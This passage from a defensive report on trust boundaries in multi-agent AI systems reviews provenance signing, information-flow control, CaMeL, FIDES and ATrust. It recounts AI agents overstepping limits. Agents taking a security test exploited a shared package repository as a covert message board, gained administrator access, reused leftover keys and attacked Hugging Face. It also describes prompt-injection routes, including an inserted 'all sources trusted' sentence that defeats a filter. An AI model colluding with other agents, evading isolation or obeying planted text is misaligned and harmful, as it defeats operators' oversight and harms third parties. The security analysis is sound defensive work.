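Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a *broker* to show that the gaps can be closed. This program of about 160 lines issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. It blocked their versions of all four threats and 11 further attacks on its design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

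These results mostly confirm that the program follows its rules. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the scenarios. A real task could need many more permissions. When one test deliberately broke an assumption by letting the attacker present the victim's workload identity, the stolen token worked. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't tested the broker with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

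The claim to have blocked the confused deputy is also too broad, because the broker can refuse only requests that fall outside the delegated task. If a planted sentence makes the shop's refund agent issue a fraudulent £200 refund, and the agent's token allows refunds of up to £200, the broker will let the payment through.

The design would also need changes before two companies could share it. The broker uses one secret key to sign tokens and to check them, so a company that could check tokens itself could also forge them. The manufacturer and the document company would have to send every token to a single broker for checking, or use signatures that anyone can verify with a public key.

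### What a signed record proves

Suppose the summary Ana receives gives the wrong end date for the German contract, and the manufacturer loses money. The document company blames the translation company, which says it never worked on the contract. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes the evidence that could settle the dispute.

When an agent releases an output, the software that runs the agent computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the output's exact bytes, and signs it. Anyone who later has the output can recompute the hash and check the signature. If a translation company runs the agent, a match proves that the company's software released exactly this text. It doesn't prove that the translation is accurate or that nobody had hijacked the agent, because the software would also sign text that an attacker dictated.

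The proof depends on trusting the runtime, its key, the registry of participating companies and the verifying program. If the runtime signs something other than what the agent released, the record is not evidence of the agent's output. If anyone can join the registry, an invented company looks the same as a real one, so the design suits a federation better than the open internet. A faulty verifier may accept invalid records.

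The consequences of a stolen key depend on how the records are linked. The paper compares three designs:

- In a *signed linked list*, each company's record includes a hash of the record before it.
- In a *Merkle chain*, each record includes one hash that summarises the whole path so far.
- In a *co-signed graph*, both companies sign each delegation between them.

A thief with the translation company's key could try to fake evidence that the document company sent the translation company a job. In the linked list or the Merkle chain, the thief can take a genuine record from the document company, compute its hash and sign a new record that refers to it. The verifier accepts the new record because these designs don't require the document company to sign the delegation. In the co-signed graph, the verifier rejects the false claim because the thief doesn't have the document company's key. The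 authority cut for a false delegation is therefore one in the first two designs and two in the co-signed graph.

In all three designs, a thief with one stolen key can still rewrite the later part of a chain if that part lies wholly within the translation company, because no other company has to sign it. If both companies' keys are stolen, the thief can also invent delegations between them.

The extra signature requires the document company's signing service to be online whenever its agent delegates. If the service refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation fails. Co-signing added little delay in a test that ran 30 tasks per design with a local language model. Tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with co-signing, 826 with the linked list and 771 with no evidence. The simpler linked list was slower than co-signing, so part of these differences probably came from variation in the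 model's speed.

The researchers also altered records in 27,000 ways that should have made them invalid, and the verifier rejected them all. This tests whether the verifier follows its rules. The argument about the stolen key rests on a proof, which assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and on one staged false claim.

### What identity cannot settle

King and colleagues exclude model alignment and content filtering from their framework and leave them to each application. Even a perfect implementation could therefore deliver a bad summary. The document agent might confuse the date when a contract ends with the last date for giving notice, or a supplier might have hidden an instruction in its contract for any AI system to leave out the penalty clause. In both cases, the right agent would present a valid token to the gateway and act for a real buyer within its permissions, and the signatures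 on the summary would be genuine.

Identity remains useful after such a mistake because it tells the manufacturer which company to hold responsible and whose credentials to revoke. The narrow token also limited which contracts the agent could misuse. But the manufacturer's assistant has to decide how to use the summary before anyone has found the mistake. It could compare the end dates with the contracts, or with the manufacturer's own register if the supplier may have tampered with the text. Checking more carefully who sent the summary would not reveal either error.

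## How content crosses between domains

A message with genuine signatures, such as the summary of the steel contracts, can still carry an instruction that an outsider planted, because a signature doesn't show where the sender got the text. Content therefore needs its own rule for what it may influence and who may receive it.

### Labels for writers and readers

*Information-flow control* is a family of methods in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents using two kinds of label. An *integrity* label records who could have written the data, and a *confidentiality* label records who may read it. *SPA* (2026) traces both ideas to classical models of computer security. Bell and LaPadula's model keeps sensitive data from destinations with no right to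 it, and Biba's keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable input.

The labels matter most when an agent mixes sources. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, which Marco isn't yet allowed to see. Marco has also emailed Alex. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco.

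| Text | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's email | Priya | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's email | Marco | Alex, Marco |
| Reply drafted after reading both | Priya, Marco | Alex |

The reply could contain anything from either email, so only someone entitled to read both may receive it. The software therefore won't let the agent send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply's readers would have been Alex and Marco, and the agent could have sent it. In general, if *W* is the set of possible writers and *R* the set of permitted readers, two labels combine as

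(*W*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*W*₂, *R*₂) = (*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

This method works even if a model loses track of where each fact came from, as Ko and colleagues worry, because software outside the model labels the whole output as if every input had influenced it. As the agent reads more, the label includes more possible writers and fewer permitted readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive. In many systems, each label has only two values (trusted or untrusted, public or secret), so one untrusted sentence makes the whole mixture untrusted.

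To be useful, a system must allow some exceptions to its limits on moving content between domains. *Endorsement* is a deliberate, checked decision to treat less trusted content as more trusted. The shop's software could endorse an order number from a customer's email after finding that number in the order records. *Declassification* is a deliberate, checked decision to release confidential content to a less confidential place, as when Alex approves sending the sales figures to Marco.

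An attacker will try to trigger these exceptions. Microsoft therefore gives a sample policy for an agent that posts to a chat channel. The agent may post if nothing untrusted has influenced its decision, or if every member of the channel may already read the content. Otherwise the software asks a person. This is a form of *robust declassification*, meaning planted text can't cause a release. But the policy still lets a message through if the agent has read only trusted material and misunderstands who should receive it.

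### A typed form in place of free text

The simplest way to control content is to restrict what a message can contain. In the travel example from Reid and colleagues, the assistant fills in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. If it leaves the departure airport and cabin class empty, the booking agent asks for them before buying anything.

Reid and colleagues present the form as a remedy for misunderstanding, but it can also limit an attacker. Suppose ordinary software accepts only a known airport code, a valid date and a cabin class from a list. No field can then hold a planted instruction to forward the traveller's passport details. The software guarantees that the receiver gets only values of the permitted types, even if an attacker fully controls the sender.

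The strength of this guarantee depends on the types. Costa and colleagues rank them by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no fixed limit. A single free-text field for "special requests" would reopen the channel that the rest of the form closed. Reid and colleagues caution that a form limits leaks of confidential information but doesn't eliminate them, since a sender can still put a secret in a permitted field.

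They rate structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments for agents under one organisation, but they give no figures for how many failures the forms prevent or how many tasks they obstruct. The obvious drawback is that someone has to know in advance what the receiver will need. The form may have no place to record that a traveller uses a wheelchair and can't change planes quickly. The form also can't detect a wrong answer. If the assistant guesses "business" instead of leaving the cabin class empty, the booking agent will buy the expensive ticket as before.

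### A planner that never reads the untrusted text

Some tasks need an agent to work with free text that no form can replace. Willison proposed the *dual-LLM pattern* for these tasks in 2023. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it, a privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted data but has no tools. "Planner" and "reader" are shorter names for the two models.

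Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails, sent to a colleague on the messaging service Slack. In a version of this task that Costa and colleagues work through, the system takes four steps:

1. The planner, which has seen only the user's request, asks for three emails.
2. Software stores the emails and gives the planner only a name for them, such as `emails_0`.
3. The planner asks the reader to summarise `emails_0`. Software stores the summary under another name.
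4. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the name of the summary. Software fills in the text as it sends the message.

One email may contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The reader may try to follow it but has no tool that sends anything, and the planner never sees the email. The design thus guarantees that the emails can't change which tools the planner uses or who receives the message. It doesn't protect the summary itself, because an email could tell the reader to return an empty one, as Costa and colleagues note.

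The pattern also doesn't protect an argument that has to come from the untrusted text. If the user says "send the report to the address in Bob's email", the reader must extract the address, and anyone able to alter that email can choose the recipient. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this with a stricter form of the pattern. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the planner writes a script instead of handling the data itself. A special interpreter runs the script, tracks where each value came from and blocks flows to unauthorised destinations.

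In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 32.2% | 44.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 0% |
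| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7% | 36.7% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.0% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 0.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 90.1% | 43.5% | 8.3% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack, but even without attacks it completed no tasks with any of the five models. Zhang and Lu were testing a rival to their own design, and a zero for all five models may partly reflect how they set CaMeL up. But a very low score is plausible, because AgentDyn tasks often require the agent to follow harmless instructions it finds along the way, such as the steps on a web page, and a planner that can't read the page can't follow them.

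The same difficulty affects any task in which the next step depends on the content. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is due today on a to-do list, the planner can't choose its tools until it knows what is on the list. *Language-Based Agent Control* therefore relaxes the ban on the reader calling tools, but uses labels to restrict which calls the reader can make after it has read untrusted data.

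### Labels tracked through the whole run

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines the two models with labels. Each tool result arrives with labels. Software maintains a combined label for everything the planner has read, and a policy engine checks the labels before every tool call.

These checks alone would prevent an ordinary agent from doing much of its work, because one stranger's email would make its context untrusted for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides a result from the planner if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. If the planner needs a fact from the hidden text, it can query the reader for an answer in a restricted form.

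Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner fetches the emails without reading them. It asks the reader whether they contain a meeting request and allows only "yes" or "no". If the planner sees "yes", it asks the reader to put the date, time and participants into a form, then passes the form to the calendar without reading it.

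A yes-or-no answer based on emails is still untrusted, because the emails determined it. A policy can treat it as trusted anyway, because a "yes" is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. An attacker can still influence whether the agent creates an event, but can't make the planner do something else.

The policy engine enforces two main rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if trusted content alone determined it, and data may go only to people its label permits. A policy can require that trusted content alone determine the tool and recipient, yet still let untrusted text form the body of a message.

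The guarantee on secrets covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent books a celebration only when sales have risen, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about sales. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all such inferences would forbid most useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because an agent's choices can then leak data efficiently. The ledger agent, for example, could leak a figure by encoding it in a series of payment statuses.

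Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares it with an ordinary agent when nobody was attacking.

| Group of tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding text prevented most of the attacks, and the policy engine stopped the rest. Averaged over the four groups, FIDES with checks completed 50% of the tasks. The ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them.

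The zero result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so the test shows what the checks can do when the designer knows where attacks will appear, which a company has to guess. For example, GitHub's tool server can label everything from a private repository as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, the customer's words are then labelled as trusted, just like the company's own.

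The labels also reveal little about an agent's judgement. In one task that the benchmark counted as complete, the user had asked for a password change if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, and the planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without looking further. The policy engine allowed the change because the planner had read only trusted fields.

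### Domains drawn by the origin of content

Google's Chrome browser uses a coarser method that doesn't require labeling each piece of text. A browser already records the *origin* of everything it loads, roughly the website that supplied it. One page can contain material from several origins, such as a shop's product list and another company's advertisement.

Google added *Agent Origin Sets* to limit its browsing agent to origins relevant to the task or to data the user has chosen to share. According to SecurityWeek, a gating function isolated from untrusted content decides which origins are relevant. Its role is similar to that of the planner in the dual-LLM pattern, because the content of a hostile page can't get that page's origin added to the list. The function also sorts the permitted origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type.

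Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) gives the example of a shopping site where the agent can read the product listings but not the banner ads. The agent can pass data it has read to another origin only if it may also act there. If a user asks it to buy a lamp, a malicious page shouldn't be able to send the agent to the user's bank, because the bank isn't one of the origins the agent is allowed to use.

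The origin sets restrict where an attack can spread, but they don't separate content by different writers on the same site. A shop's own product description and a stranger's review can have the same origin, and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names user reviews as a place where injections can appear. A review could still steer the agent towards the wrong lamp. A long list of permitted sites would weaken the protection further, since data may pass from any of them to those where the agent can act.

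The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports an attack in which one site stole data from another through OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. The paper also reports that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet meet the preconditions for this attack, assuming that an injection succeeds. This shows that Chrome is at risk, but not that data was stolen through it.

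### Widening the accepted set step by step

Zhang and Lu argue that defences reject too much because they decide what to accept before the task starts. They use "trust domain" in yet another sense, to mean the information a defence may rely on when it judges the agent's next step. In their system, ATrust, the trust domain starts with the user's request and grows as the agent works.

Each time a tool returns something, a small model trained for the purpose divides the text into segments. It marks each segment as related or unrelated to the task, given the request and everything accepted so far. The system discards unrelated segments, whether malicious or harmless, and condenses the related ones into short statements. If *E*ₜ is the accepted set after step *t* and Δ*E*ₜ the newly accepted statements, then

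*E*₀ = the user's request, and *E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ followed by Δ*E*ₜ.

In one example from the ATrust paper, a user with 1,810.00 in an account asks the agent to send Alice everything except what is needed for the electricity bill. The electricity company's page contains the billing form and a planted message telling the agent to enter the user's bank details on another site. One rival defence let the agent hand over the bank details. Another blocked the whole page, so the agent guessed that the bill was 100 and sent Alice 1,710.00. ATrust removed the planted message but kept the form, so the agent found the real bill, 156.90, and sent the correct amount, 1,653.10.

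With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.4% and raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.3% to 63.3%. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 46.7% to 1.2% and task completion rose from 70.9% to 79.1%. Task completion may have improved because ATrust removed irrelevant text that distracted the model. The growing set also seems to help prevent attacks. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, 14.0% of attacks succeeded when ATrust judged everything against the original request alone, compared with 3.6% for the full system.

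Accepting a segment in this way endorses it, but the check relies on a model's relevance rating, which is a poor substitute for trustworthiness. If an attacker changed the amount on the electricity page to 1,700.00, the false bill would be as relevant as the real one, and Alice would get 110.00. A forged notice that Alice had changed her account number could also be relevant. Once ATrust accepts a false statement, it uses it to assess later content, so one mistake could make later ones more likely.

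The model that makes these decisions also reads the attacker's text. The attacks' success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.6% to 12.1% when Zhang and Lu added the sentence "The following information sources are all trusted and useful," and to 8.3% when they used an automated method to rewrite the attacks instead. A larger model without the special training let in enough planted text for 35.1% of the original attacks to succeed. Zhang and Lu trained their model on only 1,030 examples and acknowledge that it isn't fully robust to attackers who adapt. ATrust is therefore a useful filter for an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but it can't replace an exact check on the bank transfer.

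### What separation costs, and who uses it

Many people use agents because agents can read something unexpected and act on it. A design that forbids this gives up much of the benefit. CaMeL and FIDES each reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed by more than 30 percentage points compared with an unprotected agent.

Better models may recover only part of the loss in task completion. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden results. But in Zhang and Lu's tests, Kimi-K2.5 completed the most tasks without a defence, and its completion rate also fell the most with CaMeL, by 46.6 points. A more capable planner can make fewer mistakes, but it still can't act on a page that the design prevents it from reading. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or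 2025, so results for current models could be better or worse.

The loss also depends heavily on the type of task. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as ones where the planner needs to see tool results to choose its next step, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior an attacker wants. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks. A company could use strict separation for office work and ask a person to approve the rest.

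Without separation, a company often needs a person to approve the agent's actions, since it can't sensibly let an unprotected agent make payments when nearly half of attacks succeed. Microsoft points out that labels let the software ask for approval only when an action would break a rule, and show the person which untrusted text was involved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work that reduced approval requests by letting the planner take the labels into account, without making the agent less useful. It also points out that designers still have to decide how finely to label a model's context. A single label for a whole inbox is easy to maintain but blocks far more than a label for each email.

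Companies have begun to ship these designs, mostly as options. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers must switch on. If a developer forgets to label a tool, data from that tool counts as trusted and public. Once the main model reads an untrusted item, everything after it in the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that item. GitHub's tool server can also attach labels on request. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental setting that enforces rules for some of that server's tools.

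An article in SC Media by a practitioner at the security company Sophos claims that no mainstream agent product, including GitHub's agent, has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. The claim is fair if adoption means protection that users get by default, but it overlooks experimental options. So far, these finer-grained forms of separation are largely limited to developers who choose them. Chrome's origin sets, which are coarser, have reached consumers. Google launched the browsing feature they protect, auto browse, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

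### A valid value can still be false

These designs restrict the form, source or route of content, but none establishes that it is true. A travel form can contain a real airport code for the wrong airport. The reader in a dual-model system can return a neat summary that omits the most important email. A permitted website can publish a wrong price. Even a trusted label guarantees only that the data came from an accepted source, such as the company's own ledger, which may contain a typing error.

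A designer can still use labels to decide which values to check against the company's records, such as a payment amount that came from a web page. But the company has no record of some facts. In Costa and colleagues' calendar example, the email proposes a meeting on Friday at three o'clock with Alice and Charlie. The reader can correctly answer that the email contains a request, and every field in the form can be valid, even if the sender invented the meeting. The agent could mark the event as provisional until Alice and Charlie accept it.

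## When the real domain is larger than the drawn one

In several documented cases, operators treated agents as separate, but the agents turned out to share a store, a credential or the ability to call one another. In this section, the "real domain" is the group of agents that can affect each other through unguarded links, as in the invoice system, however the operator has drawn the diagram.

### A package repository shared by 1,200 agents

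In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software.

According to its technical report, OpenAI intended each test run to have its own container, a closed environment with its own files and programs. The agents had no direct internet access but sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers fetch it from an internal package repository called Artifactory. By design, many of the containers used the same Artifactory credential.

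Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They explain that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity apart, so the agents could see signs of other agents fetching packages. The permissions needed to install a package also let an agent leave a message. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

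A designer who checked isolation one agent at a time could have missed this. A single store that every agent can read and write connects all 719,400 pairs of agents, just as the shared notes joined the agents in the invoice system. It does so even if each of the 1,200 containers passes a test confirming that it cannot open a connection to any other.

Wijk and colleagues found that the connection also let the agents reach milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Assessing one agent in isolation would therefore have underestimated the risk. By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers behind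 Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

The first missing control was at the repository, where nothing isolated one run's reads and writes from another's. The second was at the edge of the test environment. OpenAI acknowledges that withholding direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach a shared service that can itself reach the internet.

The third was a rule for when to stop a run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. The monitoring had worked, but apparently nobody had decided in advance that contact between isolated agents was a reason to halt them. OpenAI is now writing rules that treat unauthorised coordination between agents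 or runs as a trigger for escalation.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the filters and instructions it uses in its products. In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT. The incident is stronger evidence about the boundary, because the repository connected the agents whether or not they chose to use it.

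The counts are also approximate. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

### What the first repair left connected

OpenAI had already repaired the Artifactory repository once. The agents' heavy use made it unavailable on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline and built a new one. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable routes it had found and restricted the requests agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a message board on the new server.

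The repair had closed particular routes, but the agents still shared a server where each could leave something for the others to read. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or understand how significant the communication was. They had dealt with a compromised server but hadn't corrected the mistake in the partition.

Rebuilding the server also couldn't remove what a model had learned. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents could use the earlier message board. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and further training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later. One environment can therefore affect another through a model that moves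 between them, even if they share no server.

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation run, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the repository that anyone could read. They used these to regain administrator access. OpenAI reports that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The operator had treated the two runs as separate, but they shared storage that outlasted the first. The missing control was to clear that storage and replace any exposed keys between the runs, which would have left the later agents with nothing to reuse. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The company later removed Artifactory from that research environment, which eliminated the shared store instead of closing one more route through it.

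### Agents that a platform groups by default

An operator can also create a large domain by accepting a product's default settings. ServiceNow's software manages internal work such as IT support, and its Now Assist product lets customers add AI agents. An administrator who builds an agent to sort support tickets might expect it to have only the powers set in its own configuration.

The Hacker News (2025) describes three defaults that make this expectation wrong. The platform's default language model can discover other agents, the platform automatically puts agents in the same team so that they can call one another, and it marks an agent as discoverable when someone publishes it. The administrator never has to decide that two particular agents should work together.

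The security company AppOmni found that an attacker could exploit this grouping and use prompt injection to carry out unauthorised actions, even with protection features switched on. The planted text reaches an agent with a harmless job, which then calls on more powerful agents in its team. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones to extract sensitive data. The more powerful agent is a confused deputy, and models' tendency to comply with other agents makes the attack easier.

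The missing control was on the call from one agent to another. Without it, a designer has to assume that each agent can bring about anything its team can do. If agent *i* has the set of permissions *P*ᵢ, the limit for every member of team *T* is the union of all the members' permissions:

*P*(*T*) = ⋃ *P*ᵢ, taken over every agent *i* in *T*.

Suppose a team has nine agents that can only read and sort tickets. The company then publishes a tenth that can send email to outsiders. All nine may now be able to email outsiders through it, although nobody has changed their settings. A review of the new agent alone would miss this, because the risk comes from what the nine existing agents read.

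AppOmni recommends having humans supervise agents, turning off the settings that let them act autonomously, and isolating their duties. Isolating duties redraws the partition. For example, a company could put agents that read outsiders' text in one team and agents that can change records or send messages in another, and check any request between the teams.

This evidence comes from a researcher's investigation, so it shows that a route existed but not that criminals used it. AppOmni also sells a monitoring product for such agents, but the defaults are specific enough for administrators to check in their own company's installation.

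### Credentials and settings that join agents

A credential can connect two places that are otherwise separate. In Willison's GitHub example, GitHub kept strangers out of the private code, but the agent had access to both public bug reports and private repositories, so the code could leak through the agent.

The missing control was a limit on what the agent's credential could reach during one task. The owner could issue one token for the public repository and another for each private one. This would help only if a session that reads public reports doesn't also hold a private token, because an agent with both can still combine the access they give.

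When many agents share a credential, it doesn't show which one acted, and a server can't use it to apply different rules to each. OpenAI's original Artifactory setup had both weaknesses, but removing the shared credential wasn't enough to separate the agents.

Configuration files can also put two agents in the same trust domain. Suppose a developer runs two coding agents in one project folder. The first can edit any file there but can't run programs. The second can run programs, but its settings require the developer to approve each run. If those settings are in the project folder, the first agent can change them. Each agent's permissions look reasonable separately, but the limit on the second depends on what the first edits. The developer should keep both agents' settings where neither can write, and let only a person change them.

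### How a domain grows while the system runs

A partition that is correct when the designer draws it can later become wrong. One cause is what Reid and colleagues call *dynamic substrate extension*, in which the set of things an agent can reach grows while it runs to include channels, tools or addresses that nobody considered when setting the rules. They class it as a risk factor because the growth may be harmless. It becomes a failure if it leads to substrate escape, as in the Zenity Labs demonstration.

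In the simplest example, an agent connects to a new tool server. It can then reach whatever the server can reach, and it may read text from the server's other users. A fixed list of permitted services would stop a connection to an unknown one, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agents apart, because they turned Artifactory, an approved service, into a new channel. The list therefore has to specify what agents may do with each service, and the service has to enforce those limits.

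Agents that start subagents add new members and links to the domain. Subagents can keep running after an operator stops their parent, so Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown signal to every subagent. They also suggest a time limit after which a subagent stops by itself, and caps on how many subagents can run and how much computing power they can use. The time limit works even if the shutdown signal never arrives.

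Persistent memory connects sessions that run at different times. A designer who draws the domain around only the agents running now will leave out these links, including those from people who no longer have access to the system. Each saved note needs a record of its source and a deletion date, and when an agent reads the note, the software should check it as it would a new message.

Counterparties can also add links, for example by using an undeclared agent or supplying an address where the conversation should continue. Reid and colleagues advise treating such an address as content, which the agent may read but should not act on automatically.

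Approving an address once isn't always enough, because the text at that address can change. On Moltbook, the social platform for agents, a risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. A separate disclosure found that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in. An attacker could therefore add an injection to a post after a company had checked it. The company would have to check the text each time an agent fetched it, or save the approved version and give agents only that copy.

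### When to redraw the lines

We can't tell from these cases how often drawn boundaries fail. According to Reid and colleagues, the main incident databases record harms only once they are public, and companies have reputational reasons not to report the rest. Dramatic failures therefore become well known, but the data include few of the subtler ones that companies discover internally. Nobody has counted the boundaries that held, either.

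Better reports would help designers compare incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Until such data exist, designers have little basis for choosing a fixed interval between reviews. It is safer to review the partition whenever a change could add a link. The table lists changes of this kind that the cases suggest.

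| Change | How it could enlarge a domain | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds an agent to a team | Existing members may gain a route to its tools | Which members can call it, and whose text they read |
| Someone adds a shared store or credential | Its users may be able to affect one another | Who can write and who can read, including caches and logs |
| The operator replaces or retrains the model | The new model may use links the old one ignored | Whether the earlier tests still pass |
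| A run ends | The next run may use what it left behind | Stored files, active keys and surviving subagents |
| A counterparty offers a new address | The agent may move to an unmonitored service | Whether software blocks the connection until someone approves it |
| An alert shows contact between separate agents | The agents are already in one domain | Which path they used, with the run stopped in the meantime |

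A designer who finds an unexpected link can respond in three main ways. One is to separate the agents. OpenAI could have done this with the package repository by giving each run its own copy and deleting it afterwards. This would have needed more storage and probably slowed down some runs.

It could also have kept a shared server and restricted it so that agents could fetch approved packages but not leave anything another agent could see. Calling the server read-only wouldn't have been enough, because an agent can put a message in a request if the server records requests and shows them to other agents.

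The third response is to accept that the agents share a domain and set limits for the whole group. For example, if each of 1,200 agents may make 10 outside requests a minute, together they may make 12,000, so a limit that looks cautious for one agent could let the group overwhelm another company's server. Group limits may be enough for harmless work, but they were a poor choice for agents whose task was to break into software.

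### How to test a boundary

A test starts by listing the real data paths. For every store and service, the tester records which agents can write to it and which can read from it, whatever its intended purpose. Permission settings, credentials and network logs are better sources for this list than the architecture diagram. The list also covers file names, caches and error messages, because an agent may be able to write to them indirectly.

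The next step is to attempt a forbidden crossing in a test environment. The tester can give one agent a harmless random phrase and check whether an agent in a different domain can obtain it. A simple script can first try every path on the list. Later attempts should use models, which may find paths the tester left out. The tester should also repeat the attempt after the first agent's run ends, because the OpenAI agents of 19 July used material from earlier runs.

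The boundary passes the test only if the system stops the attempt, logs it under the right agent, and alerts someone who has the authority to stop the run and knows when to do so. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have failed the last requirement, because the run continued after responders identified the message board.

The chance that some agent finds an unlisted path also grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of finding the path. A test with 300 agents would find nothing about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but in a live system with 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. If that agent can tell the others, they can use the path too. Agents built on the same model aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a few clean trials are weak evidence about a large system.

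The choice of tasks can also hide a weak boundary. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they had longer to work. Tests with easy tasks and short time limits would therefore probably underestimate how hard agents will look for a way across the boundary. Testers should include some impossible tasks and let some agents keep trying.

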